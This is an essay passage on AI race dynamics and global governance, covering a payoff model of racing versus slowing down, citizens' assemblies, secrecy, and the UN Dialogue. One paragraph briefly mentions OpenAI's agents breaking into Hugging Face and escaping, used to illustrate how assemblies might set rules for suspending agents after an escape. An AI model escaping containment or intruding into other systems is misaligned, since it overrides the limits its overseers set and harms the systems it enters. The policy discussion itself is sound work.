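The best evidence that the AI race is a stag hunt comes from AI company employees. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees who appealed to the US government in July described intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone, and asked for help developing the tools to slow down together. The pressure exists in both games, because slowing down alone is the worst outcome in each. The request is more informative, since nobody who wanted to race whatever others did would ask for those tools, although employees do not decide what their companies do.

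Governments may value the outcomes differently. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that in September President Trump rejected a slowdown and told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins". If he meant it literally, he values leading alone more than a shared slowdown, and no assurance about China would change his choice. He may have been bargaining, or talking to voters. But a stag hunt requires both sides to prefer a shared slowdown, and if China's leaders believe that Washington does not, they should race as well.

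The type of game also depends on how dangerous each side thinks racing is. Suppose a shared slowdown removes the danger and is worth 60 points to a government. Winning the race alone is worth 100 points if there is no catastrophe, and a catastrophe is worth −1,000. If the chance of a catastrophe is d, racing alone is worth 100(1 − d) − 1,000d on average, or 100 − 1,100d. This is more than the slowdown's 60 points when d is below about 3.6%. An official who believes the chance is 1% is therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, while one who believes it is 10% is in a stag hunt.

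Reassurance from experts could therefore do harm, because a government that wrongly accepted a low estimate of the danger would race even if it trusted its rival completely. An accurate account of the danger, which the UN panel is trying to provide, may matter more to a slowdown than a credible witness to verify it.

Players in a prisoner's dilemma can also keep to an agreement if they meet repeatedly and can detect cheating quickly, because each can threaten to resume racing as soon as another cheats. Verification is therefore worth having in both games. The threat fails if one short burst of cheating could produce an irreversible lead, as some people expect from AI that automates AI research.

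Penalties could change the payoffs. In her August essay, Landemore suggested that countries refusing to take part might lose access to joint safety research and preferential chip supplies. This would put little pressure on the United States, which designs the leading chips and, according to the UN panel, has about 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters. The Dialogue would also be an awkward place to negotiate a slowdown because it is not allowed to discuss military AI, and much of what the two governments fear from each other is military.

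### Tasks for an assembly and tasks for experts

One objection to assemblies is that organisers need months to recruit and brief members, and by then companies may have released a new generation of models. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* replies that several juries could work in parallel and reconvene at short notice. Taiwan did something similar in 2024, when Tang was its digital minister. The government sent 200,000 text messages asking what it should do about AI-generated scam adverts. It chose 447 people by lottery from those who volunteered, and they deliberated online in 44 groups. An AI system combined their proposals the same day, and the legislature later passed a law on scam adverts with support from several parties.

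This shows that deliberation can be quick when a government wants the answer and has the power to act on it. But hardly anyone supported scam adverts, whereas a worldwide assembly on the pace of AI would face deeper disagreements, work in dozens of languages, and have no government waiting for the result.

A more general answer is to give assemblies only work that can wait. The forum post *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) separates four tasks. Assemblies are well suited to setting values, including how much risk to accept, and to reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted properly. Experts should diagnose technical incidents. Officials should choose the response to an emergency, but within limits an assembly has helped set beforehand.

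When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, for example, engineers had to find out quickly how the agents had got out. A few hundred residents could not have helped with that, but they could have decided the year before how serious an escape must be before a company has to suspend its agents, and whom the company must tell. They could also have judged afterwards whether OpenAI had done what it should.

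Xiyue's division also addresses most of the worry about secrecy, since people don't need a recipe for a pathogen to discuss how much danger from pathogens is tolerable. Reviewing a company's conduct is harder because the important evidence may be confidential. American courts already let jurors in espionage trials see classified documents without a security clearance, but they can punish a juror who discloses them. No court has that power over an assembly drawn from every country. Members might have to work from summaries, with a few of them or an expert of their choice checking the originals.

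The division is not exact. Before people can set a limit on risk, someone has to estimate what they would give up under different limits, and that estimate may determine their choice. Landemore and Tang want an assembly to help set the pace, which combines two of Xiyue's tasks. It requires a value judgment about how much delay a given gain in safety is worth, and technical estimates of how fast companies are moving and how much a delay would help. An assembly could reasonably make the value judgment and leave evaluators to measure compliance.

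### Members, mandate and money

In a 100-seat assembly that matched the world's population, about 18 members would come from India, 17 from China and four from the United States. That would be fair to individuals, but the American government already refuses to cede authority to international bodies and is very unlikely to accept it. Giving the main AI powers extra seats might win their consent, but it would undermine the assembly's claim to represent humanity.

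Authoritarian governments could also screen the invitations, or punish members after they return home for what they said. Lotteries are still possible in such countries. In 2005, officials in the Chinese township of Zeguo let residents chosen by lottery rank local building projects, and largely followed the ranking. But decisions about roads and sewers did not threaten the party's authority or national security. Anonymous online participation would give members some protection, but it would make it harder for outsiders to verify their identities. Excluding these countries would be worse, since an assembly without Chinese members could hardly reassure China.

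Nobody has given a global assembly a mandate. Lafont objects even to a national assembly that makes binding decisions for people who never chose it, and her objection is stronger for a global assembly because no world electorate exists to correct its mistakes. Landemore avoids this objection by asking only for moral authority. But her comparison with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights is too optimistic, because governments adopted the declaration in 1948, by 48 votes to none with eight abstentions. It also gained its influence over decades, while some AI companies expect extremely powerful systems within a year or two.

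Even an assembly with a government's backing can struggle to get results. When France's climate convention began, the president promised to pass on its proposals "without filter". Its 150 members made 149 proposals, and *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* says more than 60% of them are now in policy. In 2021, however, the members gave the government an average of 3.3 out of ten for how far it had taken up their work.

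The companies' role in Landemore's first stage is perhaps the hardest objection to answer. OpenAI, Google and Meta would ask the questions, run the models that interpret the answers, and hold the records. A company could avoid the question of whether to build more powerful AI by asking people only what they want AI to do for them. Landemore acknowledges this danger and wants the UN to guarantee that the companies do not end up owning a process they started. But if the UN joined only at the final assembly, the companies would already have framed the draft.

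An independent group could write the platform's questions from the start and ask a random sample of people the same questions by telephone or in person. If the two sets of results differed greatly, readers would know not to trust the platform's. The survey would cost little compared with what the companies spend on computing, and it would reach people who have never used a chatbot.

### Influence at the UN

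The first of the five tests is who sets the question. The co-chairs choose the Dialogue's main topics after consulting widely, so outsiders have some influence. The Global Network Initiative reports that participants in breakout sessions after the Geneva meeting wanted more clarity about how the agenda is set. Landemore's assemblies could set broader questions if the platforms had not already narrowed them.

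Participants in Geneva could read the panel's report but not the companies' unpublished tests, and the panel relies mainly on others' research. The assembly that Landemore and Tang propose would need much better access to act as a witness, and so far the companies have promised such access only to professional evaluators.

People could submit their views before the Dialogue, but no decision about a frontier model depended on the meeting, and governments do not have to respond to what they heard there. Landemore asks governments to commit to acting on an assembly's results, but none has done so.

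Neither the Dialogue nor a global assembly could stop a company from training a model unless governments with power over that company agreed to follow the advice it gave them. The UN bodies are also not permanent, and the General Assembly can reconsider both in the session that opens in September 2027.
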